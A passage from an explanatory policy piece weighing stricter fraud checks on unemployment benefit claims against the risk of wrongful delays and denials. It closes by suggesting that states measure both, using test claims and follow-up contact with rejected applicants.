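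Supporters of stricter controls argue that recovery comes too late and that thieves harm claimants as well as taxpayers. In the strongest version of this argument, Talcove says that agencies delay everyone when they can't tell which claims are risky, so better checks before payment could let most people through faster. ID.me's effect on processing times in California gives this some support. Talcove also points out that banks already make such checks very quickly. But a state can't turn away people it isn't sure about as freely as a bank can, because it has a legal duty to pay eligible workers.

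Critics fear that the new powers will cut off people who qualify. Representative Wesley Bell told the House that patients, older people and working families would be hurt most by halted payments. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that even well-intentioned officials would make inaccurate predictions of fraud. Michigan's false accusations show that such errors can happen on a large scale. That risk is a good reason to limit what an agency can do with a flag, but a weaker reason to oppose matching records.

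The federal order gives states a financial reason to be strict but no matching penalty for turning away genuine claimants. It calls for "measurable" plans but does not require agencies to count wrongful delays or denials. *JD Vance's War on Fraud* (GovIntegrity, 2026) also criticizes the administration for not committing to measure whether programs are becoming harder to defraud. A state could measure both its resistance to fraud and its wrongful delays and denials by sending test claims through its system and contacting a random sample of the people it rejected.
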